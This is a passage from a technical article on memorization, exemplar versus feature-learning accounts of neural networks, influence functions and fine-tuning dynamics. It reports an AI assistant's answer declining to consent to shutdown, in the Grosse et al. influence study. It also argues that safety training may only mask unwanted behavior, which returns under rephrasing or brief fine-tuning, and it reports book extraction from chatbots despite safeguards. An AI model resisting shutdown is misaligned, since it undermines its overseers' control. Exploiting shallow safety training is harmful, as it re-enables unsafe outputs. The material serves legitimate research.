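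To check that the method did not mistake good guesses for memory, they applied it to books published after the models were trained. In one such novel, the only passages that passed the test were the copyright notice and popular quotations, which also appear elsewhere. The method is more likely to miss memorized text than to count guesses as memorized. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the measured share that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the model received more of the preceding text.

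Commercial chatbots can also recall books, despite safeguards against it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from four models available in 2025. With other copyrighted books, they recovered 10% or less in most attempts. These figures describe what the models produced under particular conditions, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that recall of books can increase after fine-tuning.

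These results are compatible with the limit on capacity because a model can store some texts in full without having room for all of them. At 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs about 300,000 bits. That is roughly a millionth of what a model with 70 billion weights can hold, at the estimated 3.6 bits per weight.

Repetition probably explains much of which texts are memorized. Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from their data, but popular books and famous quotations appear many times on the web. Cooper and colleagues found that models from different companies had memorized the same well-known passages. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, however, because models of similar size memorized very different amounts of the same book. Two models about as large as Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*, though they may have seen fewer copies of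 it. The amount memorized also rose with each generation of Llama models, even though all had trained on the same collection of books.

### Separating memorization from other abilities

If a model contains both memorized passages and general abilities, it might be possible to delete one and keep the other. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this by measuring how sharply the loss curves upward when the weights move in different directions. In a direction with high curvature, even a small move raises the loss a lot.

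The loss for a single memorized passage curves sharply in a few directions, but these directions differ from passage to passage. A direction with a curvature of 50 for one text and 0 for 999 others has an average curvature of only 0.05, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 texts averages 1. Averaged over many texts, the directions used by general mechanisms should therefore have higher curvature than those used to recite particular passages.

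Merullo and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. In three of the model's 32 layers, they split two of the weight tables into components. They kept the components with the highest curvature, which together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

The edit reduced the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model could complete exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. Its recall of famous historical quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, although the researchers had not used any of them to design the edit. After an older method, which they had trained to suppress a list of other memorized passages, the model still recalled 60% of the quotations.

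Other abilities declined by very different amounts.

| Task | Performance after the edit, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text provided | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on facts fell most for the rarer ones. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city. This fits Feldman's argument, since a model has to memorize a fact that appears rarely and follows from nothing else.

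The researchers also edited an image network trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 82% of those images. Afterwards it did so for 3.5% and gave the true label for 67%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Memorization had been harmful here because the memorized labels were random.

The results suggest that the model's logical reasoning doesn't depend on the components it uses to recite passages. They are weaker evidence that its reasoning is independent of the training examples in Domingos's sense, because the edit keeps whatever matters for many texts, and that would include a blend of many similar examples.

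The separation was also incomplete, since the edited model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether arithmetic suffered because the model had memorized individual sums or because it calculates with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. They don't claim to have fully removed the memorized passages, which may well return after further training.

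## Whether networks answer new questions by similarity or by rule

A network may memorize some of its training examples without using them to answer new inputs. On the exemplar view, its answer should depend on which examples the input resembles. If the network has learned a rule instead, only the properties the rule uses should matter, and the network should handle an input unlike any example as well as one that resembles many.

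As in the psychology experiments, regular patterns cannot distinguish between these predictions. The useful tests are irregular patterns and tasks where the closest examples have the wrong answer.

### Turning invented adjectives into nouns

In their study of invented adjectives, Hofmann and colleagues compared the rule and exemplar models with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights. They chose GPT-J because its training text is public, so they could fit the two simple models to the vocabulary in that text. The rule learner merges pairs of words into increasingly general rules and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The exemplar model is Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model. They fitted each of these two models in two ways, counting every word once or counting every occurrence, which gives common words more weight.

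The test used invented adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", with 50 for each of four endings. For each adjective, the researchers checked whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to the "-ity" noun or the "-ness" noun, and averaged the results over 12 prompts. The table shows how often each simple model's result matched GPT-J's.

| Ending | Rules, words counted once | Rules, every occurrence | Exemplars, words counted once | Exemplars, every occurrence |
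|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The models tied on the two regular endings. On the other two, the exemplar model that counted every occurrence matched GPT-J most closely. For the invented word "pepulative", both rule models predicted "-ity", because that ending usually follows "-tive". That exemplar model gave more weight to very similar words such as "manipulative". Because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" 26 times, it predicted "pepulativeness", as GPT-J did.

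With 50 adjectives per ending, the exemplar model led the best rule model by only about one adjective for "-ive" and two for "-ous", and the lead for "-ive" was not statistically significant. The exemplar model that counted each word once did worse than both rule models. So the results favor one exemplar model over one kind of rule learner, and even that exemplar model's predictions differed from GPT-J's on about 30% of the irregular words.

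Hofmann and colleagues also tested GPT-J on real words. They argue that if GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule, it would not have to store them, so it should be equally confident about common and rare ones. They took adjectives for which the training text contains either the "-ity" noun or the "-ness" noun, but not both, and measured how confidently GPT-J chose the noun that occurs. For all ten adjective endings and every prompt they tried, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur over 100 times than about those that occur 10 times or fewer. The effect was largest for endings whose nouns vary most between "-ity" and "-ness". They conclude that GPT-J does not handle any of the endings by rule.

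That conclusion is too strong, because a model could store common nouns and also have a rule for new ones. The frequency effect is good evidence only that GPT-J stores information about individual nouns. The study also covers one word pattern in one model from 2021, though the researchers did test the later and more capable GPT-4 on the invented adjectives. GPT-4's choices also fit the models that count every occurrence of a word better than those that count each word once, while people's choices fit the second kind better.

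### How a small network learns to add

The best-known example of a network learning a general procedure is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network received the numbers as unrelated symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

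Comparing a new pair with the examples that look most like it does not work here. Those examples share the pair's first or second number but not the other, so they always have a different sum.

By examining the trained weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that the network uses:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
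2. It adds the two angles α and β, using the identities cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β. Going past a full turn brings the angle back around, just as sums wrap around at 113.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates the cosine of the difference between the angle for a + b and the angle for c. This score is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.
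4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. That wrong answer is different for each frequency, so adding the scores makes the correct answer stand out. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the number one higher would score about −2.

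Deleting parts of the network's output confirmed this account. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

The network did not start out this way. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but for thousands of epochs it failed on new ones. Then its accuracy on new pairs rose quickly to almost 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by repeatedly measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. They found three phases:

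- **Memorization** (up to epoch 1,400). The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). Its answers on the training pairs came to depend on the addition algorithm. From outside nothing seemed to change, because it still failed on new pairs.
- **Cleanup** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). The memorized answers faded and accuracy on new pairs shot up.

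The cause appears to be weight decay, a common training technique that constantly shrinks the weights. The algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorized list of answers does, so weight decay favors the algorithm. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never generalized.

Other networks may solve the task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the training settings leads to different internal mechanisms, though it proposes that one abstract algorithm underlies them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of particular frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training builds on whatever parts of the random starting network happen to be useful. This gives some support to Domingos's claim that gradient descent selects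 features, although the selection produces a working algorithm.

### A kernel machine that makes the same jump

Grokking, in which a network replaces stored answers with a procedure, is weaker evidence for the feature-learning view than it seems, because a kernel machine can go through the same change. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Emergence in non-neural models* using the recursive feature machine, which learns in rounds how to stretch the input space. It has no layers, and its training does not use gradient descent.

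They applied it to arithmetic modulo 61. The machine fitted its training pairs perfectly in every round, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for the first eight rounds and soon afterwards jumped to 100%. Meanwhile, the table of numbers that stretches the input space had been changing steadily. Its entry for first number i and second number j came to depend only on i − j or i + j, modulo 61, which gives the table a striped pattern. Ordinary networks trained on the same task developed similar stripes in their first layer.

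To check that the stripes were responsible, Mallinar and colleagues gave an ordinary kernel machine a random table with this pattern. This machine learned modular addition without feature learning, and did better than the one that had to discover the pattern. They also proved that, with suitable tables of this kind, a kernel machine trained on all possible pairs computes exactly the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. The proof uses a separate table for each possible answer, but the machine in the experiments used one table for all answers.

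The addition algorithm can therefore also take the form of a weighted sum of similarities to stored examples. But with its initial similarity measure, the machine got almost every new pair wrong. Predicting the network's answers from its examples requires knowing the features it has learned, and anyone who knows those features could predict the answers from the algorithm alone.

### Measuring which examples matter

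Researchers cannot reverse-engineer a large language model as completely as a network that only adds. They can, however, estimate which training examples affect a given answer. The influence of an example is how much the model's output would change if the example were removed or given more weight. An influence function estimates this without retraining:

influence of example z on f(x) = −∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

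Here f(x) is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and L(z) is the loss on the training example. Both gradients are with respect to the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. ∇L(z) shows how the example pushes on the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the push in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the weights there would raise the loss on the other examples more. The dot product with ∇f(x) then converts the movement of the weights into a change in the output.

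A network with one weight shows how the estimate compares with retraining. Let f(x) = wx, with the training examples (1, 1) and (2, 4) and half the squared error as the loss. The average loss is lowest at w = 1.8, where the network predicts 5.4 for x = 3. H is the average of the squared inputs, 2.5. The slope of the loss is 0.8 on the first example and −0.8 on the second, so their influences on the prediction are −3 × 0.8/2.5 = −0.96 and +0.96. Removing an example lowers its weight in the average from 1/2 to 0, so the estimated change in the prediction is the example's influence times −1/2.

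| Example removed | Estimated change in the prediction | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.48 | +0.6 |
| (2, 4) | −0.48 | −2.4 |

The second estimate is poor because the formula assumes a small change in the data, such as removing one example from millions, and removing half the data is a large change.

An example's influence is different from its share in Domingos's formula. In the earlier network that trained on (1, 1) and (2, 2), the second example contributed 2.4 of the predicted 3.0. But its influence is zero, because without it the network would still learn w = 1 from the other example and predict 3.

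The formula still measures a kind of similarity. Without H⁻¹, it would be the tangent kernel multiplied by a factor for how much error remains on the example. A list of influential examples therefore cannot by itself refute the exemplar view, but the kinds of examples on the list show what the model treats as similar.

### Documents behind facts and documents behind reasoning

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated H to scale the method up to models with 52 billion weights. One test examined an answer in which an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were mostly unrelated to it in meaning. For the largest model, the top passages shared few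 words with the answer but were related in theme. One was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

Influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that the models were not reciting a few memorized ones. Grosse and colleagues also found that a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For example, if the question asks for a country's capital, a passage that mentions the capital before the country should have almost no effect. A model that had learned the relation between country and capital as a general rule should benefit from either order.

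In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found that facts and reasoning depended on different kinds of documents. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

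| | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

The answers to many of the mathematical steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had little influence. The influential ones often showed how to do the calculation. For the larger model, explanations or computer code for finding a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for each of the 20 slope questions. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions, however, depended on largely separate sets of documents.

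Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by combining procedures from many documents rather than by looking up answers. They examined only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models could in principle have relied on rare documents outside it. The researchers consider this unlikely, partly because questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked the shared pattern of influence. Unexpectedly, the most influential documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones in the larger model, although noise may explain this.

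The contrast rules out a simple form of the exemplar view, in which a model answers a subtraction problem by finding the same problem in its memory. It is compatible with a form in which the model treats two texts as similar when they use the same procedure.

### How well attribution predicts the effect of removing data

These findings depend on the accuracy of the influence estimates. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks often match the results of retraining poorly. Ruis and colleagues did find that removing influential documents from a fine-tuning set hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed badly on most of the several tasks they tested. They attribute this to errors in approximating H, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning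 has converged, and the fact that changes in weights do not always correspond to changes in behavior.

Newer methods are far more accurate. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the approximation by differentiating through the entire training run to find how the final output depends on the weight given to each example. They tested this by removing random 1% subsets of the training data, retraining with the same starting weights and order of examples, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones.

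| Model | Correlation with MAGIC | Correlation with earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image network trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, a language model, fine-tuned to follow instructions | 0.97 | no better than chance |

The method requires a smooth training procedure, meaning that a small change in the weight of an example must not have erratic effects. Explaining each output also takes about as much computation as training the network. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by measuring how examples influence weighted combinations of outputs, then using those measurements to estimate the influence on each output. Their two methods did better than existing alternatives on an image network and on a language model with 92 million weights.

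MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their separate effects. The effects of small changes nearly add up for any smooth procedure, including one that learns a rule, so MAGIC's accuracy doesn't confirm that a network is a weighted sum of its examples. Removing a few training pairs from the modular addition network, for example, would probably shift its scores slightly without changing the algorithm. Removing most of them could prevent the algorithm from forming, and a sum of separate effects would probably not predict that. The results do show that training examples have measurable effects on particular outputs, which makes it possible to repeat the work on facts and reasoning with better tools.

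### Tests of resemblance and form in 2026

Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested whether learners can apply a grammatical pattern to a word with no recognizable meaning. An English speaker who reads "It blorked that" can infer that "That was blorked by it" is also correct, without knowing what blorking is. People and language models learned from active sentences only which nouns could be the subject of "blorked" and which could be its object. Wilson and Frank then tested whether the learners put those nouns in the right places in passive sentences.

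The nouns made the meaning of "blork" easier to guess in some experiments than in others. In the first experiment, white things blorked red things, a pattern that fits no English verb. In the second, buildings blorked vehicles, which fits a few uncommon verbs such as "shelter". In the third, people blorked beverages, which fits "drink" and "sip".

In the first two experiments, people did about equally well on active and passive sentences, while all the language models were less accurate on passives. In the third, which had no human participants, some models did at least as well on passives as on actives. Wilson and Frank conclude that these models succeed by treating the new verb like a known one with a similar meaning.

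This is close to what the exemplar view predicts, but the largest model had only 2.8 billion weights. The models also learned the verb through fine-tuning on a narrow set of sentences, which may have made them less likely to use any grammar they already knew. The human results leave out 38 of 118 participants, most of whom had not learned the active pattern well enough.

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested procedures instead of grammar. The main task was to find the shortest time a job could take when some steps can happen in parallel. If boiling takes 10 minutes, chopping takes 5, and mixing takes 2 and must come last, the answer is 12 minutes, the length of the longest chain of steps. They wrote the same problems in plain language, as graphs and as computer code, then trained models with up to 8 billion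 weights on one format and tested them on all three.

Training on graphs or code did not reliably help with the plain-language versions. When given a problem in plain language, one small model trained only on graphs added up all the times, which would give 17 minutes in the example. But after training on graphs and then on plain language, the model solved 78.2% of the plain-language problems, compared with 69.8% after equally long training on plain language alone.

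Lin and colleagues also found that the model's success on a problem was more closely related to how well the best-matching training problems fitted that problem's structure than to how many similar problems there were. The correlations were 0.242 and 0.176 when training and testing were in plain language. They take this as a sign of analogy, but even the larger correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in success. The similarity measure also compares the plans' structure and ignores their wording, so a model with good features for plans would show the same relation. In a footnote, they suggest that such a model may be learning a kernel that places similar procedures close together.

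### Where each account predicts better

The exemplar view predicts better for facts and irregular words. Knowing which documents mention a fact helps a lot in predicting whether a model will get it right, and knowing which common words resemble an unfamiliar adjective helps somewhat in predicting the noun the model will form from it. Small models also seem to handle a new verb best when it resembles a familiar one.

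The feature-learning view predicts better when a network has been trained enough on an exact procedure. For example, the addition algorithm predicts the trained network's answer to every pair left out of training, while guessing from the pairs that look most similar gives wrong predictions. Simple mathematics in language models also fits this view better, because the influential documents share a procedure rather than an answer. But the planning experiments suggest that a procedure can remain tied to the format in which the model learned it, so success in one format is a poor guide to performance in another.

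If similarity is measured by learned features, the exemplar and rule accounts converge, and the practical question is which inputs a model treats as alike. Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that larger models rely more on meaning and less on shared words, so predictions based on wording alone should become less reliable as models grow.

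## What each view predicts about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a further run of gradient descent, so Domingos's formula applies to it too. The main difference is that fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model instead of a random network.

### The pretrained model becomes the constant term

If time runs from the start of fine-tuning, the formula is

f(x) = f_pre(x) + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

Here f_pre is the whole pretrained model, x₁, x₂ and so on are the fine-tuning examples, and K is the tangent kernel added up over fine-tuning alone. Domingos calls the first term "simply the prior model". The formula takes this model as given, including any unwanted behavior it learned in pretraining.

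One can also apply the formula to pretraining, which splits f_pre into the original random network and a sum over the pretraining examples:

f(x) = f₀(x) + (sum over pretraining examples) + (sum over fine-tuning examples)

Fine-tuning cannot change the first sum, because that sum depends only on the weights the model had during pretraining. But the sums describe the training history, while the weights keep only totals, so safety training may still remove something rather than only add a counterweight. The formula holds whether the two sums cancel on every prompt or only on the prompts that testers tried, and which of these happens depends on the kernel.

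### The same training with different kernels

Suppose a score measures a model's tendency toward some unwanted behavior, and the model shows the behavior when the score is positive. After pretraining, the score is +2 on every prompt. Safety training then subtracts from each prompt's score 3 times the prompt's similarity to the safety examples.

| Similarity to the safety examples | Score before | Change | Score after | Unwanted behavior |
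|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −3.0 | −1.0 | Absent |
| 0.5 | +2 | −1.5 | +0.5 | Present |
| 0.1 | +2 | −0.3 | +1.7 | Present |

The behavior disappears only on prompts whose similarity to the safety examples is above two thirds. Testers who use such prompts would think the behavior was gone, but the training has only masked it.

Now suppose the model has learned features that make all harmful prompts 0.9 similar to the safety examples, whatever their wording or language. The score is then 2 − 2.7 = −0.7 on every harmful prompt, so the model doesn't show the behavior on any of them. The +2 and −3 are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from the kernel.

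Removal also requires that teaching the behavior again take about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Suppose someone fine-tunes the second model on a single harmful prompt until the score on that prompt rises from −0.7 to +1. If harmful prompts are also 0.9 similar to one another, the score on the others rises by 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53, to +0.83, and the behavior returns on all of them. With a similarity of 0.1, their scores would rise by only 0.17. A broad kernel therefore makes safety training both more thorough and easier to undo.

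Even this quick return doesn't prove masking. If the kernel stays fixed, the speed of relearning depends only on the kernel and the current scores, so a comparison model with the same kernel and scores would learn the behavior just as quickly, even if it had never shown the behavior before. The safety-trained model relearns faster only if earlier training on the behavior left it with a more suitable kernel or with scores closer to zero.

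### Is fine-tuning lazy?

These calculations assume that the kernel hardly changes during fine-tuning, as in the lazy regime. This is weaker than assuming that the kernel was fixed before pretraining, because here the kernel can contain everything the model has learned so far.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the assumption on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, presenting each task as filling in a blank. For example, they added "It was ___" to a review and compared the probabilities of "great" and "terrible".

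A kernel machine using the pretrained model's tangent kernel performed about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 16 examples per class, it scored 88.3% on one sentiment task and fine-tuning scored 89.0%. On one of the other two tasks, sorting questions by type, it scored 56.0% and fine-tuning scored 80.3%.

A kernel machine could match the accuracy of fine-tuning without describing how fine-tuning works, so the researchers also checked two conditions. The linearized model had to achieve at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel had to stay similar from start to finish. Eight tasks consistently met both conditions and had a kernel machine that performed well. The second condition was loose, since it allowed the kernel an average relative change of up to 2.

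Malladi and colleagues attribute the result to how little the model had to learn. If a pretrained model can nearly do a task already, its errors are small and its weights barely need to move. They prove a version of this for very wide networks. The explanation also fits the failures, because the prompt for sorting questions was only a colon, which barely indicated the task. By the same reasoning, safety training should be closer to lazy if the pretrained model already tends to produce the desired responses.

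Training settings also matter. On a news classification task, the kernel machine did well but fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy, probably because the most accurate runs used a large learning rate. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, made fine-tuning lazier by adding a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values. On a sentiment task, a moderate penalty reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.70, and accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0%. Stronger penalties brought the model closer to its linearized version, although the gap did not shrink steadily. The penalty common in RLHF limits changes in the outputs instead, so it need not keep the weights close to their pretrained values.

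Later work supports a weaker version of the claim that the kernel is fixed. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel of a language model changes during fine-tuning but that its main directions stay stable. It concludes that fine-tuning mostly amplifies features the model already has. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable in sufficiently wide transformers that start from pretrained weights.

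### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence from reinforcement learning comes from training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured the tangent kernel on 256 examples in a model with 3 billion weights. Reinforcement learning barely changed the kernel, while the changes under supervised fine-tuning varied much more. If this also holds for safety training, RLHF may leave a model's features more intact than training on written refusals does.

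Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, studied 13 training set-ups with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value during training. In their main experiment, the line accounted for more than 70% of the variation for most weights, compared with a typical figure of about 40% for supervised fine-tuning. The log-probabilities of tokens also changed in nearly straight lines. By extending these lines, they could predict later versions of a model well enough to replace some of the training.

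A model's gradients can change as its weights move along a straight line, so a straight path doesn't show that the kernel is fixed. Even weights that changed by more than 5% followed nearly straight paths, so Wang and colleagues concluded that small updates were not the main cause. They attribute the straightness to noisy rewards, which average out until only the most common successful patterns affect the weights. Their mathematical analysis assumes lazy training, so it can't be used as evidence that the training was lazy.

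In reinforcement learning, the sum over examples is a sum over the answers the model has just generated. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) shows that each update changes the model's output on a prompt by approximately this sum, with each answer weighted in proportion to its reward and its similarity to that prompt under the tangent kernel. The error in this approximation is small and shrinks as the learning rate decreases.

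Tomihari splits the kernel into two parts. One is the dot product of the features in the model's last layer. These features were often similar even for unrelated examples. Their average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. If all these dot products are positive, this part of the kernel raises the probability of a rewarded token after every prompt. Rewarding refusals that begin with "Sorry" would then make "Sorry" somewhat more likely everywhere. The other part of the kernel can distinguish between prompts better, so the overall effect may be more selective.

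This kind of spread could make a model refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) studies this problem by examining how training on one prompt affects the first token of the model's answer to another.

### What a single training step changes

That question comes from Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, who analyze fine-tuning one step at a time. When a model trains on one example, the log-probabilities of its answers to another prompt change by approximately

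−(learning rate) × A × K × G

G is the gap between the model's prediction and the desired answer on the training example. K is the tangent kernel of the two inputs. A accounts for the constraint that probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one answer's probability lowers others. The effect of a whole answer is the sum of the effects of its tokens.

Ren gives a longer account in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). He fine-tuned six language models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, on the preferred answers from two datasets that pair a better answer with a worse one. For 500 of the training prompts, he tracked the probabilities of several kinds of answer:

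- Rewordings of the preferred answer became more likely at first, because they resembled it. Later they became less likely, as the model's remaining error shrank and the preferred answer took up more of the total probability.
- Scrambled, ungrammatical answers resembled the preferred answer too little to benefit, and became less likely throughout.
- Preferred answers to other training prompts kept becoming more likely, even though they didn't fit the question.

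Ren suggests that the last result may explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. The model would do this because the two prompts are similar. The exemplar view would predict this, although learned features could determine which prompts count as similar.

### Why pushing down one answer can raise another

Some kinds of fine-tuning also directly lower the probability of unwanted answers. The probability of an answer is proportional to e^z, where z is its raw score, so the log-probability of an answer j is zⱼ minus the logarithm of the sum of e^z over all answers. Lowering this log-probability by gradient descent reduces the score of j in proportion to 1 − pⱼ. It also raises the score of every other answer i in proportion to its current probability pᵢ, so the most likely of these other answers gain the most.

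The table shows one large step with four possible answers. For example, pushing down D lowers its score by 0.99 and raises the scores of A, B and C by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09.

| Answer | Probability before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Training against D, which the model almost never gave, mainly makes A more dominant. B and C also become less likely, although the training did not target them. Training against A raises the probability of B more than that of any other answer. If A and B are two sets of instructions for forging a prescription, training against A makes the model more likely to give B.

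In Ren and Sutherland's simplified model, when training pushes down an unwanted answer, that answer always loses probability and the most likely of the other answers always gains. They call this the squeezing effect. It is worst when the unwanted answer was already unlikely, and it spreads more to prompts that are more similar under the kernel.

They use squeezing to explain a problem with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers without a reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, but if it runs for too long, both become less likely. According to Ren, the upward push cancels the squeezing when both pushes apply to a single token after the same text. But once two answers diverge, their later tokens follow different text, and the pushes no longer cancel. He also found that the probability of scrambled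 answers fell faster under DPO than under supervised fine-tuning with the same learning rate, as expected from squeezing. The simplified model updates only the last layer, so it cannot include changes in the features.

### What can happen to a feature

Suppose a model uses a feature to produce an unwanted behavior. On the feature-learning view, safety training could remove the feature, disconnect it from the output, or leave the feature and its connection in place and add a condition that blocks the behavior.

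A network with two weights shows the first two possibilities. The weight u builds the feature from the prompt, v passes it to the output, and the output, uv, is the strength of the behavior. The tangent kernel of the prompt with itself is u² + v², which determines how fast the output responds to further training. Safety training reduces the output from 2 to 0.01 in two versions of the network. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, so we can calculate the final weights.

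| | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| u and v before | 1.41 and 1.41 | 4 and 0.5 |
| u and v after | 0.1 and 0.1 | 3.97 and 0.0025 |
| Kernel before | 4 | 16.25 |
| Kernel after | 0.02 | 15.75 |

The two networks behave almost identically, but training has nearly removed the feature from the first, while in the second it has left the feature almost intact and disconnected it. The second network would initially relearn the behavior almost 800 times as fast as the first. The first case is removal, because the network is identical to one that never learned the behavior and had both weights at 0.1. The second case is masking, because the network would initially relearn the behavior much faster than that one would learn it.

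The second network's kernel also changed very little, so its training was close to lazy. On either view, this suggests that lazy fine-tuning tends to leave existing features in place.

If the model learned a condition instead, the score could change abruptly rather than gradually. For example, if every safety example was a direct question in English, the model might block the behavior only for such questions. The score could then be −1 on all of them and +2 on everything else. A request that closely resembled a safety example but was not a direct question in English would still produce the behavior.

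### Predictions that could tell the views apart

For the exemplar view, the table uses the tangent kernel of the pretrained model and assumes it stays nearly fixed.

| | Exemplar view | Feature-learning view | Do both predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on context | The behavior returns gradually as prompts become less similar to the safety examples | The behavior returns suddenly if a learned condition fails, or not at all if the feature is dismantled or disconnected | Both allow it to return on unfamiliar prompts, but in different patterns |
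| Cost of relearning | Low if the kernel still groups the unwanted cases together | Low if the feature is disconnected or blocked, high if it is dismantled | Yes, if fine-tuning is lazy and the comparison model lacks the feature |
| Internal traces | The pretrained model's gradients and features mostly remain | The feature remains unless training dismantles it | Yes, if fine-tuning is lazy |
| Breadth of spread | Follows similarity measured before fine-tuning | Reaches every prompt that uses the changed feature | Yes, if the kernel already reflects that feature |
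| Additivity of examples | The effects of separate examples add up, after allowing for overlap | Examples together can have effects that their separate effects would not predict | Yes for small changes, no if features change substantially |

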